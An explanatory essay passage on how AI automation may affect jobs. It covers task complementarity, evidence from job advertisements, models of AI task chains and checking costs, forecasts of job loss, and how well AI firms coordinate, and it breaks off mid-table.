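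Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with strong spillovers a "workflow". When machines can do only a few of the tasks in a workflow, workers still do some of those tasks themselves, because the practice keeps them good at the tasks machines cannot do. The new machines therefore have little or no effect on output. As machines become able to do the rest of the workflow, less human work remains that benefits from the practice. It becomes efficient to use the machines fully, and output rises by more than it did at first.

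In a second example, also with invented numbers, a job consists of four tasks that take two hours each, and every task the worker gives up adds 40 minutes to each task she keeps. Giving up one task saves two hours but adds two hours in total to the other three, so someone who judged the technology by its effect on the first task would expect it to make no difference. Giving up two tasks saves an hour and twenty minutes overall, giving up three saves four hours, and giving up all four saves eight.

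Spillovers eventually work against the worker. Trammell finds that larger-scale automation raises output even more if machines also learn by doing and can handle a wider range of tasks than any one person. If a machine does both the returns and the advice, the practice improves the machine instead of the accountant.

Both models predict that automating the last tasks matters more than automating the first, but they differ on what happens to a worker who has just lost one task. In the four-task table, the first machine multiplied output by 4.7, but that gain would disappear if lost practice cut the quality of each of the three remaining tasks by about 40%. The supermarket experiment favours focus over practice, but taking payments probably teaches a cashier little about scanning, so radiology or law would be a harder test.

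### What employers ask for after they automate

Bessen, Denk and Meng looked for signs of complementarity in American job advertisements from January 2014 to June 2019. They reasoned that if automating some tasks raises the value of doing the rest well, employers should ask for more of the detailed skills that the remaining tasks require. Their example is the bank teller, for whom sales and communication became more important after cash machines took over much of the money handling. They call this the "remainder effect".

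They could not observe automation directly, so they looked for quarters in which software developers' share of a firm's job advertisements jumped at least one percentage point above its average over the previous year. They found 5,759 such jumps, 81% of which involved the kind of software that automates business processes, such as systems for managing orders and customer accounts. They then compared firms that had just had a jump with firms that would have their first one later, and excluded computing jobs from the results.

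After a jump, the number of skills firms requested rose by about 4%, or roughly one extra skill in every three advertisements, since the median advertisement listed eight. The pay they offered rose by 8.7%, after allowing for occupation, education and experience. The increases occurred in jobs with and without degree requirements, and in both routine and non-routine work. The main exception was non-routine manual jobs. Similar jumps in the hiring of engineers and technicians had no such effect, which suggests that the software was responsible rather than a general push to hire expensive staff.

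Firms also advertised fewer jobs that did not require a degree and fewer routine manual jobs. The remaining advertisements in those groups asked for more skills and offered higher pay. Travel agents saw a similar combination of higher pay and fewer jobs.

The study supports complementarity in general better than it supports the focus mechanism. It did not measure how workers spent their time, and its pay figures are offers to new recruits, not the earnings of existing workers. Firms also did not adopt software at random. Bessen and colleagues controlled for tight labour markets, outsourcing and managers' share of hiring. For firms they could match to company accounts, they also controlled for sales growth, takeovers and a new chief executive. They accept that this falls short of a randomised trial. The study period ends before employers could use today's language models or agents, although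 31% of the events involved requests for AI skills.

### When customers do not want more

Under all of these models, a firm may still need fewer workers than before. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can now make ten, but customers still want about ten a day in total, the firm needs one worker and dismisses nine. As in the accountant's case, the outcome depends on demand, and employment grows only if a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%.

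This condition matters far more when most of a job is automated. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%, and that this part could expand to fill the day. Gans replies that lawyers might instead have less legal work, and that there might be fewer of them. Suppose the machines cost almost nothing, wages hold steady and competition passes the full saving on to clients, so the price of legal work falls by 90%. Clients must then buy ten times as much legal work to keep every lawyer employed. If each 1% fall in price raises the amount they buy by about 0.5%, that amount only triples and about a third of the lawyers remain. If it raises the amount by about 1.5%, the number of lawyers triples.

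This arithmetic counts the whole gain as extra quantity, while Kremer's model is about quality. If work improves but takes the same time, as with the accountant's advice, headcount does not change. Complementarity therefore protects employment best where customers will pay for better work and cannot get the same result by buying more ordinary work. Where customers are satisfied with the old quality, an employer can use the gain to do the same work faster and cut staff.

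### How the protection ends

Firms have the most to gain from automating the last task. Imas supposes that automating any one task costs a firm $10 million. A firm that still needs a person for 19 other tasks would spend the money and keep paying the worker, while a firm automating the only remaining task would save the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work consists mainly of a few tasks, than about management consultants, whose work combines seven or eight complementary ones. One reader of the essay pointed out that once developers elsewhere had automated most of the consultants' tasks, consulting would also be a job with few tasks left, and firms that had seen no reason to invest in automation would suddenly have a strong one.

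The wage equation in Bessen and colleagues' model also makes the final stages the most dangerous for pay. When people do $N-I$ of the $N$ tasks and there are $L$ workers, the wage is

$$W = \frac{N-I}{N}\cdot\frac{Y}{L}$$

so each newly automated task reduces the fraction of output per worker that goes to wages. If people go from doing 20 tasks to doing 19, output per worker has to rise by about 5% to keep the wage where it was. If they go from two tasks to one, it has to double.

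Models of the whole economy show a similar reversal. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the remaining steps, while automating the entire task lowers it. The reversal is particularly sharp in an example from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which assumes plentiful capital and strongly complementary tasks. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, wages fall steeply, by about 85% in total. These thresholds depend on the assumed amount of capital and degree of complementarity, and with less capital the stretch in which workers gain most is much shorter.

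Autor explains the reversal by asking whether anyone would notice if people stopped coming to work. While some tasks still need people, the rest of the work depends on them, and the value of an extra worker grows as fast as output. Once computers can do every task, an extra worker is worth only the computing power they save, which stays constant however large the economy becomes. The $3,000 ceiling in the four-task illustration is the same idea applied to one job. Autor also reports a result by Jones and Tonetti that supports Cowen's optimism if some tasks permanently require people. In that case, labour's share of income approaches 100%. Whether such tasks exist depends on what machines can do and what customers want, which can't be determined from any of these models.

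Total labour income can also collapse while pay in the surviving jobs holds up. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a job as a set of $\tau$ core tasks, and the job disappears only when machines can do all of them. If machines can do a fraction $\beta$ of all tasks, and core tasks are scattered independently among them, a job disappears with probability $\beta^{\tau}$. With ten core tasks per job, about 0.1% of jobs disappear when machines can do half of all tasks, 11% when they can do 80%, and 60% when they can do 95%. Assuming independence makes jobs look safer, because the tasks within a job tend to resemble one another and a machine that can do nine of them can probably do the tenth. In the extreme case where all of a job's tasks become automatable together, 80% of jobs, rather than 11%, would be gone when machines can do 80% of tasks.

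## The view that agents absorb runs of neighbouring steps

Garicano and colleagues argue that tasks stay with the worker when they are hard to hand over. The same difficulty can also push work towards AI. Suppose an agent already does the steps before and after a certain step. Giving that step to a person means stopping the agent, checking its work so far and restarting it afterwards. Letting the agent carry on may take less time, even if a person would do the step better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, turn this idea into a theory of which steps go to AI together.

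### One check for several steps

Their example is a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. A step is *manual* if a person does it without AI, *augmented* if AI does it and a person checks the output, and *automated* if AI does it and passes the output to its own next step without a person checking it. When the data scientist asks for a draft report, and the AI finds the data and runs the analysis along the way, the second and third steps are automated and the fourth is augmented. These three steps form an AI chain, which the worker experiences as a single task.

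In the short-run version of the model, the worker's job and wage are fixed, and using AI costs the firm nothing beyond the worker's time. Let $t_i^A$ be the time a person needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt at step $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the attempt succeeds. The worker repeats the attempt until it works, so an augmented step takes $t_i^A/q_i$ on average. A four-minute check with a 50% success rate therefore takes eight minutes. In a chain that runs from step $\ell$ to step $r$, the worker checks only the last output, but every step has to succeed. The expected human time is

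$$\frac{t_r^A}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \cdots \times q_r}$$

The probabilities multiply, as qualities do in O-ring production. Adding an earlier step to the chain makes each attempt more likely to fail but doesn't lengthen the check. The calculation no longer includes the time it would take to check that step by itself.

In a long row of identical steps, if AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the worker checks each one separately, the worker makes an average of 1.11 checks per step. Checking only at the end of each ten-step chain reduces this to 0.29, even though a chain succeeds only 35% of the time, and no other length does better. At 99% reliability, the best length rises to about 100 steps. Below 50%, chaining identical steps does not reduce the number of checks.

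Steps that differ can produce odder results. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, with their time units read as minutes, a workflow has these three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | Chance that AI succeeds | Cheapest way to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | With AI, 4.4 |

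Under the standard task model, a person does the first two steps and AI does the last, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three in a row, the total falls to $4/(0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.9)$, or 15.6 minutes. Each attempt takes the worker four minutes, and about one in four succeeds.

AI therefore does the middle step, even though a person would need 6 minutes for it and AI, used on that step alone, would need 11.7. The reason is the first step, which takes a person 25 minutes and which AI rarely gets wrong. AI's work on the first step can be checked quickly only if AI also does the middle step. The last step alone would not justify giving AI the middle one, since chaining just those two would take 14.8 minutes, against 10.4 for doing them separately. With the other numbers unchanged, AI would continue to do the middle step until its success rate there fell to about 12%.

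Demirer and colleagues prove that, however large a person's advantage over AI at a step, giving that step to AI can be cheaper with certain neighbouring steps. They also prove that making AI more reliable at the step or either of its neighbours never returns the step to the person. Both proofs hold the rest of the workflow fixed, so they do not determine the best plan for the whole workflow.

### The same steps in a different order

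If neighbouring steps matter, two jobs made of identical steps can differ in how much AI they use. Another example has two steps that suit AI and two that do not. Each step that suits AI takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, and AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. Each of the other two, like the middle step above, takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 minutes to check, and AI succeeds at it 30% of the time.

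Using AI on one step at a time never saves time here. An easy step would take $6/0.7$, or 8.6 minutes, compared with 8 by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, chaining doesn't help either, because the fastest chain of two neighbouring steps takes 16.7 minutes, compared with 14 by hand. The firm therefore uses no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come first, one chain covers both in $6/0.49$, or 12.2 minutes. The hard steps take another 12 minutes by hand, for a total of about 24.2. An exposure score that counted the AI-easy steps would be 50% for both orderings.

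In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports that Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, contrasts lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research, slides and examples in one block before the class, so AI can prepare all of them and the lecturer can check the result once. A tutor does similar things between a student's questions, which leaves AI only short stretches of work. The February 2026 version of the paper adds that AI may still reach tutoring through systems that conduct the whole session.

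Working out the cheapest plan for a long workflow means comparing many arrangements, so Demirer and colleagues also propose a *fragmentation index* that approximates its cost. Set the time for every check to 1, and imagine knowing in advance at which steps AI would succeed on the first try. Each unbroken run of successes then needs one check, and each failed step costs whichever is less, doing it by hand or repeating it with AI. The index is the average total over all the ways the attempts could turn out. Let $c_i$ be that lesser cost for step $i$, and set $q_0 = 0$. If no step takes less time by hand than a check does, the index is

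$$\sum_i (1-q_i)\,c_i \;+\; \sum_i (1-q_{i-1})\,q_i$$

The first sum is the average cost of the failed steps, which is the same whatever order the steps are in. The second is the average number of unbroken runs, which is lowest when the steps AI does reliably are next to one another. If four steps have the success rates from the example, and each takes one unit of time to check and two to do by hand, moving the easy steps together lowers the index from 5.03 to 4.87 and the true minimum cost from 6.86 to 6.04.

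The index moved in the right direction there but understated the saving. Demirer and colleagues prove that, under the same condition on manual times, the index lies between a quarter and five quarters of the minimum cost. These bounds allow two workflows with the same minimum cost to have indices that differ by a factor of five, so the index is a poor guide to small differences between jobs.

### Why a small improvement can reorganise the work

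Better AI makes longer chains worthwhile, and the switch from one arrangement to another is sudden. In the model, the general quality of AI is a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and AI succeeds at a step with probability $\alpha^{d}$, where $d$ is the step's difficulty for AI. The middle and last steps from the first example, with difficulties of 11 and 1, can be treated as a two-step workflow.

When the AI's quality, $\alpha$, is below 0.5, the firm doesn't use it and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step and a person does the hard one, which takes $6 + 4/\alpha$ minutes in total. Above 0.92, the firm chains the two steps and the work takes $4/\alpha^{12}$ minutes. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about half a minute, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves more than six minutes.

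Gains shrink between these *reorganisation thresholds* because the firm applies a better AI to the same steps. They typically jump at a threshold because each further improvement applies to more steps at once. In the example, the rate at which time falls as quality rises goes from 4.7 to 134.1 at the second threshold. Gans and Goldfarb's firms also automate several tasks together, but to free the worker's time for the remaining tasks. Here the firm does so to reduce checking, and with perfect AI the person's part shrinks to a four-minute check.

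Demirer and colleagues compare this pattern to steam power, electricity and computers, which raised productivity substantially only after firms had reorganised around them. Shahidi went further in the interview with Burnham, saying that adoption costs outweigh the gains until a firm reaches the threshold. The short-run model leaves out these costs. In the model, a firm below the first threshold does not use AI and loses nothing, so the model explains a delay in the gains from AI but not an initial loss.

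### Evidence from records of AI use

Demirer and colleagues tested the short-run model on two datasets. They did not test the part of the paper in which firms redraw jobs, because too little time has passed for those changes to appear.

One dataset covers 872 occupations and about 18,000 tasks from O*NET, with each task treated as a step. Human raters working for Eloundou and colleagues judged that AI could substantially speed up 44% of the tasks. Anthropic's published records of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, indicate that people use AI for 13% of them. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

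The other dataset comes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), whose members write down business processes such as procurement in the order people carry them out. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes. Here the order comes from people, but the information on AI is limited. Demirer and colleagues tried to label each step by its most similar O*NET task, but only 15% of steps had a close enough match. They treated the rest as unexposed to AI and done by hand, which left 12% of steps exposed and 4% done by AI.

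The theory predicts that steps done by AI will come in runs. In the O*NET data, the average run is 1.45 steps long, at the very top of the range that 1,000 random reshuffles of the same tasks produced. The APQC average is 1.16, compared with 1.09 in reshuffled data, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But these averages imply that most runs are only one step long, at least 55% of them in the O*NET data and at least 84% in the APQC data. Runs would also form without any chaining if the steps that suit AI happened to be next to each other.

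A second test deals with part of that problem by comparing similar tasks in different occupations. For instance, astronomers and statistical assistants both analyse data, but they do different tasks before and after. Across 10,708 such tasks, AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one before, and 11 points more likely if it also did the one after. Comparing tasks only within groups of related occupations reduced each figure to 5 or 6 points, which is still large given that AI does only 13% of all tasks. Whether AI did the tasks two steps away made little difference. When Demirer and colleagues kept only the tasks that GPT-5-mini rated most alike, and compared them within the same activity, the figures were 6 points for the task before and 9 for the task after.

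Differences between occupations in overall AI use cannot alone explain the result. Reshuffling the order of tasks within each occupation leaves its overall AI use unchanged, and the real estimates were higher than nearly all the reshuffled ones. The APQC data are too sparse for this test. The O*NET results are weaker for conversations that Anthropic classes as automation, in which the user mostly hands the work over. Within related occupations, having AI do a neighbouring step raises the chance of automation by only 1 or 2 percentage points, which is often too little to distinguish from zero. This is partly because only 4% of tasks are classed as automation.

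The third prediction, that scattered exposure leads to less use of AI, has the weakest support. Demirer and colleagues measure scatter by supposing that AI does every exposed step, counting the separate tasks that people would still have, and dividing by the number of steps. A five-step job with two neighbouring exposed steps would become four tasks and score 0.8. In February 2026 they reported significantly less AI use in O*NET occupations with more scattered exposure. But in a later version of the paper, a rise of one standard deviation in scatter went with a fall of 0.01 to 0.09 standard deviations in AI use, which is indistinguishable from zero.

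The earlier result probably came from mismatched definitions. The February regressions used a narrow definition of exposure for the control but a broader one to measure scatter, so the scatter measure also reflected how many steps were exposed. When the February version used the narrow definition for both, it found no significant effect either.

In the APQC processes, the effect has the predicted sign at all eleven levels of strictness that Demirer and colleagues tried when matching steps to O*NET tasks. In the simplest version of the analysis, it is statistically significant at eight of them. But its size varies from 0.11 to 0.63 standard deviations, with no steady trend as the matching gets stricter. The claim that the order of steps matters as well as their number therefore depends, for now, on a dataset in which AI does one step in 25.

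The absence of an effect in the O*NET data is not strong evidence against the theory, because the order of the tasks there is uncertain. Given shuffled steps from 345 APQC processes, GPT-5-mini put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and recovered the full order in 24% of cases. When checked against computer records of 215,715 cases that organisations had handled, it put 68% of pairs in the right order. Two steps can be in the right order without being adjacent, and the theory is about adjacent steps. Some O*NET tasks may also have no fixed order. Errors in the order are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

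None of these tests measures chains directly. If someone asks Claude for an analysis, checks it carefully and then asks for a report, the tests would count a run of two steps, even though the person skipped no checks. The tests therefore show that people use AI for neighbouring steps. People would do this if they were saving on checks, but they might also do it because the conversation already contains the material for the next step.

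### How much the gains depend on the final check

The formula for a chain assumes that failures are independent, that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step, and that the final check catches every error. Some of these assumptions matter more than others.

Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently could make the estimated success rate too low or too high. If a misunderstood request ruins several steps at once, the whole chain succeeds more often than the product of the steps' probabilities. At the extreme, the three-step chain would succeed 30% of the time and take 13.3 minutes instead of 15.6. But an early output might be good enough to pass by itself and still make the next step harder for AI, which would lower the chain's success rate.

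Independence between attempts matters more, because in the formula the worker tries again until the chain works. Some cases are beyond the AI, and it will fail on them every time. If a second attempt never succeeded where the first had failed, and the worker went back to the step-by-step arrangement after one try, the average would be about 30 minutes and the saving would shrink from 20 minutes to 5. Shahidi made a related point to Burnham about a step that is very hard for AI: "that single task is going to undermine the entire operation."

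Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check. They reply that chaining would still save time as long as the extra checking took less time than the added step would take by itself. The saving would be smaller, however. In the row of identical steps with 90% reliability, suppose each step in the chain added a tenth of the original checking time. The best chain would then have six steps instead of nine or ten, and the time per step would rise from 0.29 to 0.50 of the original checking time.

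The three-step example depends more on how long checking takes. Checking the first step alone takes 25 minutes. The chain skips that check because the example assumes that a four-minute look at the final output would reveal any mistake made in the first step. If each attempt took more than about nine minutes to check, working step by step would take less time. Whether a short check is enough depends on the work. A program that crashes reveals an earlier mistake at once, but a report can read well even if an earlier step used last year's data.

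The assumption that the check never misses an error carries the most weight, because the best chains often fail most of the time. The ten-step chain fails on 65% of attempts and the three-step chain on 74%. Let $Q$ be the probability that an attempt succeeds and $e$ the share of faulty outputs that the checker passes by mistake. The share of accepted outputs that are faulty is then

$$\frac{e(1-Q)}{Q+e(1-Q)}$$

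If the checker misses one faulty output in twenty, about 13% of the outputs delivered by the three-step chain are wrong, compared with about 0.5% when AI does only the last step. Missed errors also make the chain look faster, because the worker stops retrying sooner and the average time falls from 15.6 minutes to 13.6. The model does not include the cost of faulty outputs that get through. If these errors are expensive for a firm, it would choose shorter chains than the length given by the formula, with a person checking more of the steps in between.

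## The view that AI will replace whole jobs or whole organisations

A person still checks the output at the end of an AI chain. Separation costs, complementary tasks and final checks all protect workers who keep part of a job, but not workers whose whole job goes to AI. In the tax example, the accountant kept a strong bundle because splitting it would have raised the cost of a return from $42 to $54. A system that prepared the return and advised the client for $30 would save the firm $12 without splitting the bundle. A firm that refused to switch might lose its clients to a rival with no accountants.

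### Amodei's claim about entry-level office work

The best-known prediction of this kind comes from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Amodei's wording has shifted several times since. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he suggested that the 10% of a job left to people could expand, but Fortune (2026) reports that he also warned of "big disruption" because AI is moving faster than earlier technologies.

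In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sees a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite efforts to prevent it. He gives no number or date in that passage. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework released with the essay, sets out plans for unemployment at about 5%, at about 10% and at an unprecedented level. In November, Puri (2026) still reported the five-year warning in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, but described it as applying to "some" entry-level office jobs.

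Amodei thinks lasting job loss may be intrinsic to AI because it "broadly replicates human cognition", and this reason matters more for bundling than his numbers do. If he is right, the tasks in an office job will become automatable at about the same time, which is when having many tasks protects a job least. Fortune (2025) reported a stronger claim by two Anthropic researchers. One said that current algorithms could already automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data, and the other expected this within five years. Such data is hard to collect. For example, the impressions that a radiologist cannot put into words are also hard to record for training.

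### Competence and coordination

An AI that could do every office job might still be unable to run an office. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, study the step from doing the jobs to running the organisation by modelling firms made up of people, copies of an AI, or both. They stress that their results are scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts.

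They separate two kinds of ability. *Competence* is skill at the work itself, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. *Coordination* is the ability to work with others, and it governs how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In their main example, a firm with $m$ members, competence $L$ and average coordination $k$ produces, per member,

$$L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{k-1}$$

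The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the loss from divided attention and garbled messages, partly offset by what members gain from one another's work. When $k$ is below 1, the loss eventually outweighs the gain, and output per member peaks at

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-k} - 1$$

| Coordination | Best size | Output per member at that size, with competence of 1 |
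|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.58 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 |

Doubling competence would double every figure in the last column and leave the best sizes unchanged. Better coordination increases size much more than productivity. Between the first row and the last, the firm grows 29-fold while output per member only doubles. If coordination exceeds 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues concede that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, so the exact numbers matter less than the threshold at 1.

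A firm's competence depends on combining skills. In the example, competence is the harmonic mean of the members' average scores for coding and writing, which penalises weakness in either. Working alone, a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 on both would be more competent than any of these coders or writers alone, but less competent than the team if it coordinated no better than the team does. Tests that compare AI with one person at a time therefore overstate the threat to an organisation whose members have complementary skills.

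### Gradual and sudden displacement

Imas and colleagues then follow twelve such specialists, six coders and six writers, as AI improves. Each specialist could earn 1 elsewhere, and a copy of the AI also costs 1.

In one path, the firm starts with both specialists and AI. AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI's two skill scores rise from 3 to 3.4. Specialist employment falls from 4.58 (the model allows fractions), reaching zero when the scores are about 3.3. The decline is gradual because a mix of people and AI outperforms either alone for a while, and the best mix contains fewer people as AI improves.

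In the other path, specialists work in human-only firms. AI's skill scores stay at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. A human team of six produces 13.8 per member. By the formula above, an AI-only firm produces 12.2 per copy at a coordination of 0.80 and 13.7 at 0.85. Once coordination rises slightly above 0.85, AI-only firms are cheaper, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero. This happens without any manager deciding to automate a task, and the cost of separating tasks inside the human firms has no effect on it.

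Employment figures would not signal this collapse in advance, though pay might. Imas and colleagues show that when human-only and AI-only firms compete, the ratio of a person's pay to the cost of an AI copy equals the ratio of their outputs. In this example, pay would fall from about 1.13 times the cost of an AI copy to 1 times that cost before all the jobs disappeared.

### Why coordinators gain first and lose later

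The model also contains coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but good at helping others work together. In a version where people could earn only 0.25 elsewhere, two coordinators join the twelve specialists. The table gives pay relative to the cost of one AI copy.

| Ability of AI | Specialists | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| Average human competence and coordination | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 |
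| Better than anyone at both skills, with coordination unchanged | Earn 0.39 in human teams | Earn 0.48 working with AI |
| Average competence, with coordination above 1 | All employed | Some unemployed |
| Better than anyone at both skills, with coordination above 1 | Employed | Unemployed |

Highly competent AI makes coding and writing abundant, but its copies still interfere with one another's work. A person who helps the copies coordinate raises the whole team's output, and the gain is larger when the copies are more competent. Coordinators therefore become more valuable than specialists. Once AI coordinates well enough by itself, firms no longer need human coordinators, who lose their jobs before specialists do.

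In this table the coordinators' own pay falls from the start, so they gain only relative to specialists. These figures do not measure what either group can buy, because AI also makes the firms' output cheaper. In another example, coordinators' pay rises before it falls, because better AI coordination makes firms larger and coordination is worth more in a large firm. But Imas and colleagues give those coordinators a score of 1.5, far above the 0.97 used in the table. Managers could count on a period of rising pay only if they were much better coordinators than the AI they worked with.

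The same reasoning could explain Amodei's focus on entry-level work. Imas and colleagues suggest that AI comes closest to matching the abilities of junior staff, while senior staff keep an advantage in coordination. That advantage would delay their displacement but not prevent it.

### Who gains when coordination becomes cheap

AI could also change organisations by helping human managers coordinate human workers. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models this case. Each worker takes up a share $c$ of a manager's time, so a manager can supervise $1/c$ workers. AI reduces the routine part of that share, but some consequential decisions still need a person, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. The share therefore falls towards a floor $f$ and never below it:

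$$c = f + \frac{c_0 - f}{1+\gamma K}$$

Here $c_0$ is the share without AI, $K$ the amount of AI and $\gamma$ its effectiveness. With Farach's illustrative values of 0.3 for $c_0$ and 0.06 for $f$, a manager who could supervise three workers without AI can eventually supervise sixteen with enough of it. By his approximation, a workforce of 1,000 would then need about 64 managers instead of 429. With no floor, the number of managers would keep falling towards zero.

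Managers who can make the remaining decisions quickly gain the most in the long run. If one manager's floor is half another's, the first eventually earns about 57% more under Farach's pay rule, however much AI helped either of them with routine work. Farach assumes these floors rather than measuring them. The model also leaves out AI workers and AI-only rivals, so it can show how a human firm might become flatter but not whether that firm would survive.

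Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI to break up large firms. When every service provider has to connect to every other, 20 providers need 190 connections and 100 need 4,950. If each connects once to a shared protocol, they need only 20 and 100, which makes it easier to buy work from outside specialists. Klein and Wieczorek predict a few very large "orchestrators" that route requests, many tiny specialists that carry them out, and trouble for firms in between that do both. They limit the prediction to fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law and software, and expect consolidation in steadier fields such as logistics.

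Klein and Wieczorek argue that skilled people in small firms could earn far more, provided that platforms and AI developers do not take the surplus, while workers in easily replaced roles would earn less. Their main precedents are companies such as WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and 450 million users in 2014. But a messaging service needs very little labour per user, so it is a weak guide to legal or medical work. Klein and Wieczorek also run a company that builds this kind of infrastructure. They leave a full test of the theory to later research, and acknowledge that the saving disappears if checking a job means reconciling every provider's work with every other's, as in financial settlement.

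In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) doubt that the specialists would keep much of the gain. An orchestrator that controls the customer's interface can copy a specialist's service, send requests elsewhere or learn from the traffic, even if the protocol is open. They think lasting value will stay with whoever controls professional sign-off and the records behind it. A law firm could buy citation checks from anyone, but someone must still be accountable for the brief it files.

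In Imas and colleagues' account, AI firms grow because copies of an AI work well together inside one firm, while in Klein and Wieczorek's, firms shrink because dealing with outsiders becomes cheap. Both effects could occur, and firm size would depend on the balance between them, but employees of conventional firms are at risk either way.

### What could keep people employed

Comparative advantage is the main economic argument against complete replacement. A firm compares output with cost, so it may hire people who are worse than AI at everything if their pay is low enough. Suppose the specialists in the sudden path could earn only 0.25 elsewhere instead of 1. Human teams could then produce up to 55 units for each unit of pay, and AI with a coordination score of 0.85 would need a competence of about 16 instead of 4 to replace them. This is why specialists in the last row of the table keep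 working even though AI is better than they are at everything.

However, it protects employment better than pay. As AI improves or computing gets cheaper, people have to accept lower wages to compete, and they leave once they can do better elsewhere. Imas and colleagues describe only AI that has just passed the thresholds and do not claim that specialists would keep their jobs after further progress.

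Limited demand can also protect human firms from giant AI firms, which are cheap only if they can sell an enormous amount. The specialists in the table survive by serving a niche market where buyers want at most 200 units, and twelve specialists can produce 165. But a small market does not protect human firms from small AI firms. In the sudden path, AI-only firms needed only about eleven copies each to undercut the human teams.

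The prediction of a giant firm also depends on AI's coordination score rising above 1, and Imas and colleagues cite estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 for current agents. Even above 1, growth might bring modest gains. At a score of 1.04, expanding from a thousand copies to a million raises output per copy by about 32%. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent one firm from taking over.

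Displacement depends on whether a team with fewer people, or none, can produce the same output more cheaply, rather than on that threshold. All the specialists lost their jobs when AI coordination was 0.96 in the gradual path and about 0.85 in the sudden one. Tests of a single agent cannot show whether such a team would be cheaper, so Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output changes as developers add identical copies, with the computing power for each copy held fixed.

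## The view that firms will redraw jobs

There were still many weavers after the power loom arrived, but their job changed. Freund and Mann list the job's tasks over time, using James Bessen's research on the records of a Massachusetts textile company. Weavers at hand looms did fourteen kinds of task. By 1883 weavers did nine, two of them less often than before, and they spent more of their time fixing faults and minding several looms at once. A forecast in 1820 that the job would either stay the same or disappear would have been wrong.

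Some economists expect AI to change office work in a similar way. In most of the arguments so far, the tasks in a job are fixed, and the question is whether a machine will remove some or all of them. But given time, a firm can also regroup the tasks. When AI makes some tasks quicker or work easier to pass on, the cheapest grouping may be one that no firm has used before.

### The price of a broad job

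In their theory of AI chains, Demirer and colleagues hold the worker's job and wage fixed, but over a longer horizon they let the firm redraw jobs and let wages adjust. They assume that a worker's hourly wage is the sum of the skills that all the job's tasks require, and that the firm pays this wage whichever task the worker is doing. A professor, for instance, earns the same hourly rate for wiping the board as for teaching.

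For a job whose tasks require skills $c_b$ and take times $t_b$, the wage bill for each unit of output is

$$\left(\sum_b c_b\right)\left(t^H + \sum_b t_b\right)$$

where $t^H$ is the time the worker spends handing the result to the next person. The last worker in the sequence has nobody to hand it to, so $t^H$ is zero there.

If hand-offs took no time, a firm would give every task to a different worker and never pay anyone for a skill they weren't using. The time hand-offs take makes it worthwhile to combine tasks. A cleaner would wipe the board for less than a professor, but the professor would have to stop the lecture, find the cleaner and explain what to wipe. How long a hand-off takes depends on where the firm divides the work. A finished design is easier to pass on than a half-finished one, because whoever takes over unfinished work has to reconstruct what the last person knew.

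Demirer and colleagues give an example with three unnamed tasks. Suppose the tasks are a law firm's work for one client. Interviewing the client requires 3 units of skill and takes an hour, drafting the documents requires 1 unit and takes two hours, and negotiating with the other side requires 2 units and takes two hours. Briefing someone else after the interview takes three hours, but passing on a finished draft takes half an hour. If each job must consist of consecutive tasks, the firm can divide the work in four ways.

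| Jobs | Wage bill if hand-offs took no time | Wage bill with hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 9 | 18.5 |
| Interview and drafting together, negotiation separate | 16 | 18 |
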